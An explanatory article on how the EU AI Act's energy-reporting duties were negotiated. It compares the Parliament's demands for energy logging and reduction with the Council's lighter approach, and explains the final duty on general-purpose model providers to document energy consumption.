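# Energy and environmental reporting duties in the EU AI Act: Parliament versus Council

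## How the AI Act was negotiated and which energy duties it contains

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. During the 2023 negotiations, the European Parliament wanted the companies behind sensitive AI systems and large AI models to measure, log and reduce their use of energy and other resources. The text of the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, contained no comparable duty. The adopted law keeps only a small part of Parliament's demand. Companies that offer general-purpose AI models must document each model's energy consumption, measured or estimated, and give the figure to regulators on request.

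Concern about data centres' electricity use lay behind the demand. Bundesnetzagentur's *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guidance page from the German regulator for networks and AI, cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres used up to 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and a forecast that their electricity demand will double by 2030. These figures cover all data centres, and AI's share, let alone that of any one model, is much harder to establish from outside.

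### From proposal to law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts proposals for laws such as the AI Act. The directly elected Parliament and the Council can each amend a proposal, which becomes law only when both adopt the same text. Before they negotiate, each agrees on a mandate that sets out its negotiators' position. The Council's first mandate is called a general approach. The two institutions then negotiate in closed meetings called trilogues, which the Commission also attends. The member state that holds the Council Presidency for that half-year represents the whole Council. Both institutions then vote formally on the text their negotiators have agreed.

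The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by risk, banned a few uses, and put its strictest product rules on high-risk systems, meaning those used in areas that the law lists as sensitive, such as hiring or credit. It left the environment to voluntary codes of conduct, so no company would have had to measure or reduce its environmental impact. Under Article 69, the Commission and a board of national regulators were to encourage companies to sign up to these codes, which could cover, for example, environmental sustainability, accessibility for people with disabilities, and the diversity of development teams.

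European Sources Online, a documentation service on EU affairs, lists the dates of the later steps. The Council adopted its general approach on 6 December 2022, and the Parliament voted its position on 14 June 2023. The first of five political trilogues took place the same day under the Swedish Council Presidency. Spain took over the Presidency in July and led the other four. The last trilogue began on 6 December 2023 and lasted three days, and the negotiators reached an informal agreement on 9 December. The Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act was published in the Official Journal, the EU's law gazette, on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August 2024.

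### Who has to do what

Six provisions of the adopted Act bear on energy reporting. Only the one in the first row obliges companies to produce an energy figure.

| Provision | Who has to act | What they produce | Who receives it | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a) with Annex XI | Providers of general-purpose AI models, with an exception for open-source models | Technical documentation that includes training compute and energy consumption | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes, with fines |
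| Article 53(5) | The Commission | A delegated act on how to measure and calculate | Providers, who would have to follow it | The Commission may choose; its act would bind providers |
| Article 40(2) | The Commission, then the European standards bodies | A request for standards, then the standards | Any provider that wants to use them | The Commission must ask; companies need not follow |
| Article 95(2)(b) | The AI Office and member states, as promoters | Codes of conduct on environmental impact | No recipient named | Voluntary for companies |
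| Article 112(6) | The Commission | A report on energy standards and the need for binding measures, by 2 August 2028 | Parliament, Council and the public | Yes, for the Commission |
| Article 112(7) | The Commission | An evaluation of the voluntary codes, by 2 August 2028 | No recipient named | Yes, for the Commission |

### The duty to document energy consumption

A provider is the company or body that develops an AI system or model and places it on the market under its own name. The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into their own products. The large language models behind chatbots are the usual example.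 The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

The central rule is in *Article 53*, which the European Commission's official page gives as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers must draw up technical documentation covering the model, its training, its testing and its evaluation results, and keep it up to date. *Annex XI*, reproduced in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents. In Section 1, point 2(d) covers the computational resources used for training, for example the number of floating-point operations (the elementary calculations a chip performs), together with training time and other relevant details. Point 2(e) covers the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model".

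A provider that does not know its energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used, but the law gives no formula. Suppose a training run took 10^25 floating-point operations on hardware that completes 4 × 10^11 operations per joule, after accounting for cooling and idle time. Dividing the operations by the efficiency gives 2.5 × 10^13 joules, or about 7 gigawatt-hours. The efficiency figure is an assumption, and a provider that assumed half the efficiency would report twice the energy. Two companies with identical training runs could therefore report quite different figures and both comply.

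The wording also leaves open which energy use point 2(e) covers. Point 2(d) is expressly about training, but point 2(e) refers to the energy consumption "of the model" and mentions neither training nor inference (running a trained model to answer its users). It sets no unit or reporting period. The list omits water, raw materials and carbon emissions. Section 1 applies only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so a small provider could argue for supplying less documentation. Neither Article 53 nor Annex XI requires anyone to use less energy.

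Providers must give the file to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models, and to the national authorities only if these bodies ask for it. Confidentiality rules cover whatever they obtain. The Act also requires providers to share information about these models more widely in two ways, but neither requirement covers energy use. Providers must give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own systems, but the minimum list of contents, Annex XII, has no energy item. They must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Act gives businesses, researchers and journalists no right to the numbers they would need to compare models by energy use.

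Article 53 lets providers prove compliance in several ways. Until a harmonised standard exists, they can rely on a code of practice, and the 2025 Code of Practice includes a form with a place for energy data. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

Open-source models are largely exempt from the documentation duty. Article 53(2) exempts a model if its free licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and if the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and information on its architecture and use are public. This exemption is odd for energy reporting. Anyone with suitable hardware can download such a model and measure how much energy it uses in operation, but only the provider knows how much energy went into training, and the exemption frees the provider from recording it.

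The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whose providers must document energy consumption whatever the licence. These are the most capable general-purpose models, and the Act presumes that a model is one of them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 briefing by the law firm White & Case, notes that energy consumption is one of the factors that can put a model in this class, and infers that providers have a reason to keep it low. That incentive looks weak, because Annex XIII, which lists the criteria, uses the estimated energy consumed in training as one possible proxy for the amount of computation. A provider that did the same computation on more efficient chips would have little reason to expect a different classification.

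### Measurement methods and standards

The drafters seem to have foreseen that figures would be hard to compare without a common method. Article 53(5) allows the Commission to set out how providers should measure and calculate the items in Annex XI, in particular points 2(d) and 2(e). It would do this through delegated acts, which are binding measures that fill in or amend details of a law. The stated aim is "comparable and verifiable documentation". Such a method would bind every provider covered by the duty, but the Commission is not required to adopt one and has no deadline.

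The Commission has that power for five years from 1 August 2024. The power renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time. A new delegated act enters into force only if neither objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. Under Article 53(6), the Commission may also amend Annex XI in light of technological developments, which might let it ask for more detail on energy. It probably could not make the figures public that way, because the rule on who receives the file is in Article 53, not in the annex.

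The other route to a common method is harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the rules the standard covers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the Commission must request standards on reporting and documentation processes that improve the resource performance of AI systems, for instance by reducing the energy and other resources a high-risk AI system consumes over its lifecycle. The request must also cover the energy-efficient development of general-purpose AI models.

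This is the only place where the adopted Act connects high-risk AI systems with energy consumption, and the connection is weak. The presumption of compliance helps a company only where a standard covers something the Act requires. The Act has an energy requirement for general-purpose models, in point 2(e), but none for high-risk systems. Annex IV requires the technical documentation of high-risk systems to state the computational resources used to develop, train and test the system, but not the energy used. A company that followed an energy standard for a high-risk system would therefore gain no legal advantage.

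The Commission sent its first standardisation request in May 2023, many months before the Act was final, according to *Article 1*, a page from the Sustainable Digital Infrastructure Alliance (SDIA). The alliance calls the resulting list of duties for AI companies meagre. Bundesnetzagentur reports that the standards bodies have not yet delivered the energy standards, and concludes that the detailed requirements for documenting energy and resource efficiency remain undefined.

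### Voluntary codes and the review of 2028

Article 95 keeps the Commission's 2021 idea of voluntary codes of conduct. The AI Office and the member states must encourage these codes, and one of the subjects listed, in paragraph 2(b), is how to assess and minimise the environmental impact of AI systems, including through energy-efficient programming and efficient ways to design, train and use AI. Providers, deployers (the organisations that use an AI system in their work) and associations of either can write a code. It should have clear objectives and indicators to measure progress.

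Reviews under Article 112 could lead to stricter rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 112*, the Commission must report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on progress towards standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models and assess whether further measures are necessary, "including binding measures or actions". The report goes to the Parliament and the Council and is public. By the same date, and every three years after that, the Commission must separately evaluate the voluntary codes, including those on environmental sustainability. Neither review changes the law by itself. The Commission would have to propose an amendment, and the Parliament and the Council would have to agree on it.

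The remaining environmental references create no duty to report energy use. Article 1 lists environmental protection among the Act's aims. Providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents, including those that seriously harm the environment, but ordinary electricity consumption is neither an incident nor a malfunction. In exceptional cases, Article 46 lets authorities admit a high-risk system to the market before its conformity check for reasons that include environmental protection. Article 59 lets developers in a supervised test environment reuse personal data for certain public-interest projects, including work on climate change and energy sustainability. These last two provisions concern the use of AI to help the environment, not the resources AI consumes.

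### Dates, fines and the amendment of 2026

The documentation duty has applied since 2 August 2025 to models that came onto the market on or after that day. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's published answers to companies' questions. For the first year, providers faced no sanction for breaching the duty, because the original timetable, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application*, delayed Article 101, which covers fines for providers of general-purpose models. The fines and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand the documentation and fine a provider that has none or that supplies incorrect or misleading information. According to White & Case, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

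A week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force. It left Articles 53, 101 and 112 and Annex XI unchanged, and its changes to Articles 40, 95 and 97 do not alter the energy provisions. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for those in the listed sensitive areas and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. The high-risk rules contain no energy duties, but the postponement does delay the requirement to document computational resources under Annex IV.

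## The Parliament's case for binding environmental duties

The Parliament adopted its negotiating mandate by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the official summary of the vote. The Commission had proposed voluntary codes, but the mandate added environmental duties to the binding rules for high-risk AI systems and for foundation models, the Parliament's term for broadly trained models that developers can adapt to many tasks. It mainly required companies to build AI so that someone could measure what it consumes. It did not limit electricity use or require companies to publish their consumption.

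### The clauses adopted in June 2023

The broadest clause, Article 4a(1)(f), covered every AI system and foundation model. The voted text in the European Parliament's *AI act* (2023) required everyone subject to the law to make "best efforts" to follow six general principles. One of them, social and environmental well-being, meant developing and using AI "in a sustainable and environmentally friendly manner". The article's second paragraph removed most of the clause's force. Providers of high-risk systems and foundation models would satisfy the principles by following the specific rules for those products, and for all other AI the principles applied "without creating new obligations". The Commission, however, had to include the principles in its requests for technical standards.

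Article 12(2a) was more concrete and would have required providers to design high-risk systems with logging functions that record energy consumption and allow the measurement or calculation of resource use and environmental impact in all phases of the system's lifecycle. The Parliament added this duty to an article that otherwise deals with event logs, the automatic records that help an investigator reconstruct what a system did. Providers and deployers would have had to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 12(2a) did not oblige anyone to send the figures to a regulator or to reduce them. It was also poorly suited to training, because a finished system can log the electricity it uses in operation, but only its developer can record what was used to train it, before the system existed.

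Article 29a required deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, and point (g) extended the assessment to any reasonably foreseeable harm to the environment from using the system. On paper this was the toughest environmental clause, because a deployer that could not find a detailed plan to mitigate the risks it had identified would have had to refrain from using the system and inform the provider and the national authority. However, the article exempted AI that helps to run critical infrastructure, such as energy grids and waterworks, where environmental damage seems most likely. Point (g) also did not mention energy consumption, so a deployer could have read it as covering pollution or accidents but not electricity use.

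Article 28b(2)(d) placed two duties on providers of foundation models, including open-source models. Providers had to design and develop the model using applicable standards to reduce energy use, resource use and waste, and to increase efficiency. They also had to build in the ability to measure and log the energy and resources the model consumed over its entire lifecycle and, where technically feasible, its other environmental impact.

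Only the duty to reduce consumption had to wait for standards. The sentence suspending "this obligation" until the Article 40 standards are published comes directly after that duty and before the sentence on measuring and logging, which has no such condition. Providers would therefore have had to make consumption measurable as soon as the article applied, while the duty to reduce it could have been delayed for years if the standards bodies were slow.

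### How the clauses took shape

The Parliament's environmental demands date from early 2022, well before ChatGPT drew public attention to the electricity use of large models. That January, Margrete Auken, a Danish Green, proposed in *68 Amendments of Margrete AUKEN related to 2021/0106(COD)* that developers report training time, resource use and the expected energy costs of using the AI over its lifetime, and send carbon emission reports to regulators. She also wanted the event logs of high-risk systems to cover energy efficiency, an early version of what became Article 12(2a). Her most far-reaching amendment would have classed any AI system with a very high environmental impact as high-risk, whatever its purpose.

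In *15 Amendments of Marie TOUSSAINT related to 2021/0106(COD)*, Marie Toussaint, a French Green, went further still. She wanted an assessment of whether training a model for a particular task was proportionate to its carbon footprint. The assessment could have stopped the training if the predicted environmental harm exceeded the social, environmental and economic benefit, or if a solution without AI worked equally well. The June text contained no similar provision.

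The demand also came from outside the Greens. In the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on the Environment, Public Health and Food Safety* (2022), the committee's rapporteur (the member who drafts its position), the Spanish liberal Susana Solís Pérez, warned that the Commission's proposal did not sufficiently protect the environment. The committee wanted the environment added wherever the law protected health, safety and fundamental rights, so that systems with major negative effects on it would count as high-risk. It adopted some of Auken's wording, including a call for member states and telecommunications companies to publish the energy performance of AI technologies and data centres. The committee also praised AI as a climate tool, saying it could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by up to 4% by 2030. It wanted AI used for the green transition but worried that the technology's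 own footprint would offset some of the gains.

The internal market and civil liberties committees, two others, led the work on the Act under the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache. On 27 April 2023, the political groups reached a provisional deal that committed them all to support the compromise. Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* reported that the deal included environmental records for high-risk systems and environmental standards for foundation models. At the Greens' request, AI that manages critical infrastructure would also count as high-risk if it posed a severe environmental risk. The Greens' parliamentary group, Greens/EFA, later listed environmental obligations among its successes in the law.

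The May 2023 compromise draft still contained a separate article on the sustainability of high-risk systems, which was considerably stricter than the text the Parliament voted on in June.

| Subject | Compromise draft, May 2023 | Text voted in June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems: reducing energy use, resource use and waste | Providers must design for it, using state-of-the-art methods and applicable standards | No equivalent duty |
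| High-risk systems: recording consumption | Required | Required, in Article 12(2a) |
| High-risk systems: how to measure | The Commission may set procedures in delegated acts, so that systems are comparable | Left to standards, common specifications and guidelines |
| Foundation models: reducing consumption | Required, using state-of-the-art methods and applicable standards | Required, using applicable standards |
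| Foundation models: what waits for standards | Unclear, because the waiting sentence follows both duties | Only the duty to reduce consumption |

The draft contained both the separate article and the shorter sentence that became Article 12(2a), so the negotiators were probably choosing between a full regime for high-risk systems and a logging requirement. They chose the logging requirement. The last row of the table shows a small gain for foundation models. The drafters moved one sentence, which made clear that measurement did not depend on the standards bodies.

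Some members doubted that the subject belonged in the Act. In the Appraise Network's *Twin transition* (2024), Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss, reported an argument in the Parliament that the EU's ecodesign regulation already dealt with sustainability. He described foundation models as the one exception, because training them takes so much energy. The ecodesign regulation covers physical goods, so it could set efficiency rules for servers but would hardly regulate a developer's decision to train a larger model on them.

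### The reasons for compulsory measurement

The supporters' first argument was that nobody can regulate consumption sensibly without knowing how large it is. The Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch gave two purposes for disclosure in *Ensure minimum transparency on the ecological sustainability parameters for all AI systems* (2023), a paper supported by the digital-rights group Access Now. Users and the public would learn about the ecological impact of AI, and lawmakers would find out where problems lay and whether they needed to act. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), Voss's group, proposed similar wording for the May draft. It wanted a common measurement method to provide a baseline that the Commission could use to judge whether to regulate further. This helps explain why a broad majority could accept the clauses, since members who opposed limits on consumption could still vote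 to collect the data.

They also argued that developers hold the data. An outsider can estimate a model's electricity use from its size and hardware, but the developer knows how many chips ran and for how long. Auken therefore put the reporting duty on developers, and argued that tools for calculating emissions already existed. After the negotiations, the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to Germany's Greens, published a commentary, *The EU AI Act and environmental protection*, with examples of how little companies revealed. OpenAI did not disclose estimates of the water it used to train and run ChatGPT. In Cerrillos, Chile, residents had to go to court for information about a planned Google data centre that would have used about 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day. The Chilean case concerns a building rather than a model, and a duty on model providers would not have helped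 the residents much, but it shows that a company may withhold such figures until a court intervenes.

The third argument was that voluntary codes would not change this. AlgorithmWatch wrote that the codes in the Commission's proposal did "not go far enough". The Heinrich Böll Foundation pointed to the EU's code of practice on disinformation, which researchers have repeatedly criticised as ineffective. That is evidence by analogy, because no codes under the AI Act existed in 2023. The better evidence was that developers were already free to publish their energy data, and the supporters could point to only a few that did.

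### What the campaigners asked for

AlgorithmWatch published its paper in April 2023, as the political groups were finishing their deal. The paper was part of a wider campaign that began with a joint statement by 123 organisations in November 2021. AlgorithmWatch demanded public transparency about the resource consumption and greenhouse gas emissions of all AI systems, "irrespective of risk level", covering design, data management, training and the underlying hardware and data centres.

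The amendments AlgorithmWatch drafted were more modest than the demand. Providers of any AI system would have had to document its environmental parameters and the methods used to reduce its impact, but hand over this information only on request. Only providers of systems listed in the EU's database, which covers high-risk and certain other systems, would have published an environmental assessment there. AlgorithmWatch also supported an impact assessment by deployers that expressly included energy consumption, and wanted the Commission to consider environmental harm when adding new uses to the high-risk list.

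The Parliament adopted the impact assessment without the reference to energy and allowed the Commission to consider environmental harm when extending the high-risk list, but it did not adopt the general documentation duty. Providers would have had no binding duty to record the consumption of an AI system that was neither on the high-risk list nor itself a foundation model.

### The Oeko-Institut on feasibility

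Three months into the trilogues, the Oeko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, published the most detailed assessment of these clauses. In *The European Parliament's amendments to the AI Act*, Gailhofer, Führ and Gröger (2023) recommended that the negotiators adopt the clauses as widely as possible. The German Environment Agency funded the research project behind the paper.

They judged the duties feasible because other digital services already had workable methods. One such method, Green Cloud Computing, follows accepted life-cycle assessment standards and calculates the greenhouse gas emissions, energy use, resource depletion and water use of services such as video streaming and online storage. Gailhofer and colleagues argued that it also works for AI and can assign a share of the total to each individual use. Large cloud companies already told customers how much energy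 their computing used, and programmers could use free software to estimate their code's energy use as they wrote it. The developers of the open-source language model BLOOM had published energy information in its model card, the document that describes a model to its users.

An AI system's energy use is harder to predict in operation than in training because it depends on how many people use the system. Gailhofer and colleagues suggested that providers estimate it from the type of application, the amount of data and the expected frequency of use, then correct the estimate by monitoring the live system. Providers of high-risk systems already had to monitor performance after release, so monitoring energy use as well would take little extra effort.

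On reducing consumption, they cited research which found that the choice of model design, data centre and processor can cut the carbon footprint of training by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The possible energy saving is smaller, because part of the carbon reduction comes from using a data centre with cleaner electricity.

All this gives good reason to think a company can produce a figure, but less reason to think two companies' figures would be comparable. The paper itself notes that consumption depends on the infrastructure, the energy source and the data, and that the Parliament had left the choice of method to later standards and specifications.

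### Why risk class is a poor guide to energy use

The institute's main objection was to the scope. The Act classes a system as high-risk because of what it could do to people's health, safety or rights, which is a poor indicator of how much electricity it uses. In *Ecological alignment of Artificial Intelligence*, Oeko-Institut's press release on the paper, Peter Gailhofer says that providers would have to assess environmental risks for systems that "do not pose any particular ecological risks", while especially sensitive ones could be left out.

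Two hypothetical products show the size of the mismatch. Suppose a small company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool processes 50,000 applications a year at 1 watt-hour each, so it uses 50 kilowatt-hours a year, less than many refrigerators. Because hiring is on the list of sensitive areas, the tool would normally be high-risk and would need energy logging under Article 12(2a). Suppose also that a chatbot answers a billion questions a day at 0.3 watt-hours each. It uses about 110 gigawatt-hours a year, roughly two million times as much as the hiring tool, but Article 12(2a) would not apply to it because general conversation is not on the list.

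Gailhofer and colleagues proposed size-based thresholds for disclosure. A provider might have to disclose its environmental impact once its computing equipment draws, for example, 10 kilowatts continuously, or once the service's turnover reaches €100,000 a year. The power threshold would separate the hiring tool, which averages about 6 watts, from the chatbot, which averages 12.5 megawatts. The turnover threshold would not separate them, because a hiring tool could earn €100,000 while using almost no electricity.

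The foundation-model clause answered the part of the objection that concerns the largest energy consumers. Gailhofer and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, since the Parliament defined foundation models by their training on broad data at scale, which takes a lot of energy. The model behind the chatbot would have fallen under Article 28b(2)(d) whatever the chatbot's risk class, and its provider would have had to make energy consumption measurable in both training and use. By the same logic, the duty to reduce consumption that the negotiators dropped for high-risk systems would probably have saved little electricity.

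The clause did not cover large AI systems that use no foundation model, such as a specialised system for placing advertisements. It also did little about indirect harm, which comes from what a system does rather than from the electricity it uses. Gailhofer and colleagues mention farming software that leads to overuse of fertiliser and self-driving cars that circle the block to avoid parking. They wanted the high-risk list to include AI that controls hazardous industrial plants and water facilities, which EU environmental laws already define.

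They also doubted that the authorities would discover such harm by themselves. Environmental damage is often spread thinly and appears late, so there is rarely a single victim to complain, and regulators are short of staff. The paper therefore called for rights of action for environmental associations and access to company data for approved researchers. According to the paper, the Parliament was cautious presumably because its members did not want to appear hostile to innovation.

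## The Council's case for lighter duties and the compromise of December 2023

The Council adopted its mandate unanimously in December 2022, six months before the Parliament voted on its own mandate, so the governments had not yet had to take a position on the Parliament's energy clauses. The best evidence of how they later treated those clauses is a series of notes that the Spanish Council Presidency sent to the member states' ambassadors before the trilogues. The notes are largely tables showing the Commission's, the Parliament's and the Council's wording side by side, followed by a draft agreement. Colours mark each row as settled or still open.

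### What the Council's mandate contained

The Council's mandate had no equivalent to the Parliament's clause on energy logging, but it did address the environment elsewhere. It classified serious damage to the environment as a serious incident and left environmental sustainability to the voluntary codes that the Commission had proposed. It also required the instructions for a high-risk AI system to state the "computational and hardware resources needed". This information mainly helps customers decide what equipment to buy, although a skilled customer could use it to roughly estimate the electricity bill.

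The Parliament also wanted providers of high-risk systems to identify and manage risks to the environment, but the Council's version of the same article covered only health, safety and fundamental rights.

Article 4b of the Council's mandate covered general-purpose AI systems, meaning those that can serve many purposes, if customers might use them in high-risk areas. Article 28b of the Parliament's mandate covered the underlying foundation models, before anyone built them into a product. The Parliament wrote its requirements into the law, while the Council let the Commission adjust the requirements later through implementing acts, which are detailed measures that a committee of member states votes on.

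Leaving the details to a later implementing act would probably not have produced an energy duty. Under Article 4b, the Commission would have adapted the rules for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems. In the Council's text, those rules did not cover energy consumption, and an implementing act could hardly have added a new subject.

### The arguments for lighter duties

The Presidency's notes do not explain why the Council refused energy logging, so the case for lighter duties has to come from other participants and from what the governments wrote about other parts of the law.

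Irina Orssich, a Commission official who worked on the Act, later gave the most direct explanation, that energy use was "hardly possible to measure". If companies use different methods, regulators cannot compare their figures, and a company that chose the wrong method in good faith might face a fine. The Parliament's own text lends her claim some support. In it, the Parliament instructed the Commission to develop a common method for reporting the energy and resources that high-risk systems consume, which would have been unnecessary if the industry had already agreed on one.

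Orssich worked for the Commission, so her remark does not prove what the governments thought. The Oeko-Institut had also argued during the trilogues that workable methods existed. Orssich's objection is stronger against a duty to log consumption over a system's whole lifecycle than against a duty to record an estimate. The Presidency itself proposed that providers of general-purpose models document the amount of computation used in training, the training time and the hardware type, which is most of the information needed for such an estimate.

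The Council raised concerns about small companies throughout its papers, but not in connection with energy. In the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 17 October, the Presidency discussed risk management for general-purpose AI and wanted to avoid "disproportionate burden, especially on smaller actors". The Council's mandate also let small and medium-sized companies replace the prescribed technical documentation for high-risk systems with equivalent documentation, and exempted micro and small companies from the high-risk rules for AI used to assess credit or to set prices for life and health insurance.

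The Presidency gave up the second of these concessions in September 2023, reasoning that harm to a person's rights does not depend on the size of the company. Energy is different, because a small company's system usually consumes less. Many small companies also rent their servers and build on another company's model, so they would have had to get the figures from their suppliers. These are good reasons to exempt small users of electricity from the logging duty, but much weaker reasons to exempt the developers of the largest models, few of whom are small companies.

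A third argument was that energy policy does not belong in a product-safety law. Kai Zenner, the parliamentary adviser, reported a version of this argument in the Parliament, where some members thought the EU's ecodesign rules already dealt with sustainability. The Council's papers fit this argument better than the other two. Under the Council's wording of Article 12, logs are meant to identify risky situations, support monitoring after a system is on the market, and check how it operates. A record of electricity consumption would rarely help with any of these. The argument's weakness is that leaving energy out of the AI Act did not add it to any other law.

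### How energy logging fell out of Article 12

By late September, the negotiators' staff had prepared Articles 8 to 12, which contain most of the core requirements for high-risk systems, for confirmation at the third trilogue. In the Council of the European Union's note of 25 September, the basic logging duty is marked green, for provisionally agreed, and largely follows the Council's wording. Energy logging, in Article 12(2a), is marked red. The Presidency used red for points that had to wait for a decision on larger political issues, such as prohibitions, governance, general-purpose AI and law enforcement. It did not explain which issue was delaying the energy logging clause.

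Two months later the row was still red, but it now contained the entry "Council position: not accepted". The Council of the European Union's note of 24 November lists twelve topics for the final trilogue, none of them energy. None of the six questions the Presidency put to the ambassadors in that note concerned energy logging. Some governments may have given reasons when the Presidency consulted them in meetings and by questionnaire earlier that month, but the note does not report any.

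In exchange, the Parliament got the sentence in Article 40 that requires the Commission to request standards on resource performance. The Presidency proposed that this sentence replace the common methodology the Parliament had wanted from the Commission. The Presidency described the sentence as "part of the compromise" and had already marked it green.

The Parliament had asked for a duty to log consumption and a public authority to define how, but it received only the request for standards. If the Council had objected only because consumption was difficult to measure, the negotiators could have kept the logging duty and suspended it until a method existed, as the Parliament had done with its duty to reduce the consumption of foundation models. They may have considered this, but the notes contain no such proposal.

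The environment disappeared from the impact assessment at about the same time. The Council's mandate did not require an impact assessment, but the Presidency told the ambassadors that they would have to accept some version of it to get a deal with the Parliament. The Presidency proposed a version that would be "relatively light and easy to comply with", limited to public bodies and private companies that provide services of general interest. The draft left out the Parliament's point (g), on harm to the environment, and the ban on using a system without a plan to mitigate its risks.

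### General-purpose models and the "limited additions"

The negotiations over large models took longer. In October the Presidency outlined a possible compromise much closer to the Parliament's approach. All developers of such models would have to document the model and its training, evaluate it with standard tests, and give information to the companies that build on it. The most capable models would also need outside testing, a system for managing risks, and independent compliance checks. The outline contained no duty to measure, record or reduce energy consumption.

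In November, however, France, Germany and Italy called for codes of conduct for these models in place of statutory rules. Their proposal threatened all of Article 28b, including its energy clause. But it was a general objection to regulating models by law, and does not show that any of the three governments opposed energy measurement in particular.

The Presidency's next proposal lay between the two positions. In the Council of the European Union's note of 28 November, the Presidency promised "only very limited obligations" and made codes of practice the main way for providers to show compliance. It then asked the ambassadors whether they could accept "some limited additions" to the future codes, covering measurements of energy consumption and applying only to models with systemic risk. The note does not identify who had asked for the additions, although it was most likely the Parliament.

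The offer would have covered few models, because the draft set the presumption of systemic risk at 10^26 floating-point operations of training compute, ten times the figure in the adopted Act. At the hardware efficiency assumed in the earlier example, a training run of that size uses about 70 gigawatt-hours. A model below this threshold could still have qualified through its reach, which the draft presumed to be significant once 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to the model.

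The offer was also nearly voluntary. A provider that did not join a code could show by other means that it met its legal obligations, and the draft imposed none on energy. The draft list of technical documentation covered computation, training time and hardware, but not electricity. A company could therefore have declined the code, documented everything on the list, and never calculated its energy consumption.

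The ambassadors gave the Presidency a revised mandate at meetings on 29 November and 1 December. The notes do not record how they answered the question about energy.

### What Microsoft asked for

In a September 2023 paper, Microsoft asked the negotiators to exempt foundation models that are not commercially deployed from several points of Article 28b, including point 2(d), the energy clause. The clause would still have applied to the models that Microsoft and its competitors sold, but not to research models and others that never reached customers. Training such a model can take as much electricity as training a commercial one.

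The adopted Act excludes research models, as the Presidency's draft of 28 November already did. This partly matches what Microsoft wanted, but the Presidency's notes do not connect the exclusion to Microsoft, and a legislator could have had other reasons for excluding research. The notes also do not attribute the rejection of energy logging, or the narrow offer on codes of practice, to any company or trade association.

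### The December deal

The final trilogue produced a broader energy duty than the Presidency had put to the ambassadors eight days before the talks began. The first descriptions did not make this clear. Press accounts and the Parliament's announcement on 9 December said that providers of the most powerful models would have to report on the models' energy efficiency.

The adopted text differs from those accounts in three respects. It covers more than just the most powerful general-purpose models. It concerns energy consumption, the amount of electricity used, rather than efficiency, which relates that amount to the work done. And although newspaper readers may have expected public "reports", the provider must keep the figure in a file for the authorities and need not publish it.

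The notes do not explain how the duty became broader, but the drafting suggests that it took only a small change. The Presidency's draft already required every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, including the computation used in training. The negotiators only had to add a line on energy to turn an optional part of a code for a few models into a binding duty for many. Allowing providers to estimate the figure also addressed much of the objection that energy use was hard to measure.

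The drafters also dropped the type of hardware used in training, which was on the November list, and replaced it with "other relevant details" in the adopted list. To check an energy figure against the reported computation, a regulator needs to know which chips were used, and now depends on the provider considering this relevant.

Two further changes favoured the Parliament. The request for standards now also covers the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models, which was not in the November draft. The threshold for systemic risk fell to 10^25 operations, a compromise between the Council's figure and a lower one the Parliament had initially wanted. This reduction brought more open-source models under the documentation duty.

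The method of measurement remained open, but the Commission would have to set it by delegated act, which gave the Parliament a say. In November the Presidency had told the ambassadors that it would insist on implementing acts wherever the two institutions disagreed about which type of act to use, because implementing acts involve the governments more closely.

The Council got nearly everything it wanted on the environment more generally. In September the draft had listed the environment, in brackets, among the risks that providers of high-risk systems must manage, and in November it still appeared in brackets in the article on human oversight. The Presidency reported the outcome in the Council's note of 26 January 2024, which asked the ambassadors to endorse the deal. Environmental protection remained in Article 1 as one of the law's purposes, but all later references to risk covered only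 health, safety and fundamental rights, "in line with the Council's mandate". The note's summary of the rules for general-purpose models runs to more than a page and does not mention energy. The governments probably regarded the new line as a minor concession.

### What became of each clause

The table compares the Parliament's environmental clauses with the adopted Act, using the article numbers of each text.

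| The Parliament's clause, June 2023 | What the adopted Act contains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1: protecting the environment is one of the law's purposes | The same purpose, in Article 1 | Kept |
| Article 4a(1)(f): best efforts to develop and use AI sustainably | A principle in the non-binding recitals, and codes of conduct under Article 95 | Made voluntary |
| Article 7: the Commission may consider environmental harm when it extends the high-risk list | Only health, safety and fundamental rights count | Dropped |
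| Article 9: providers of high-risk systems manage risks to the environment | Only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Dropped |
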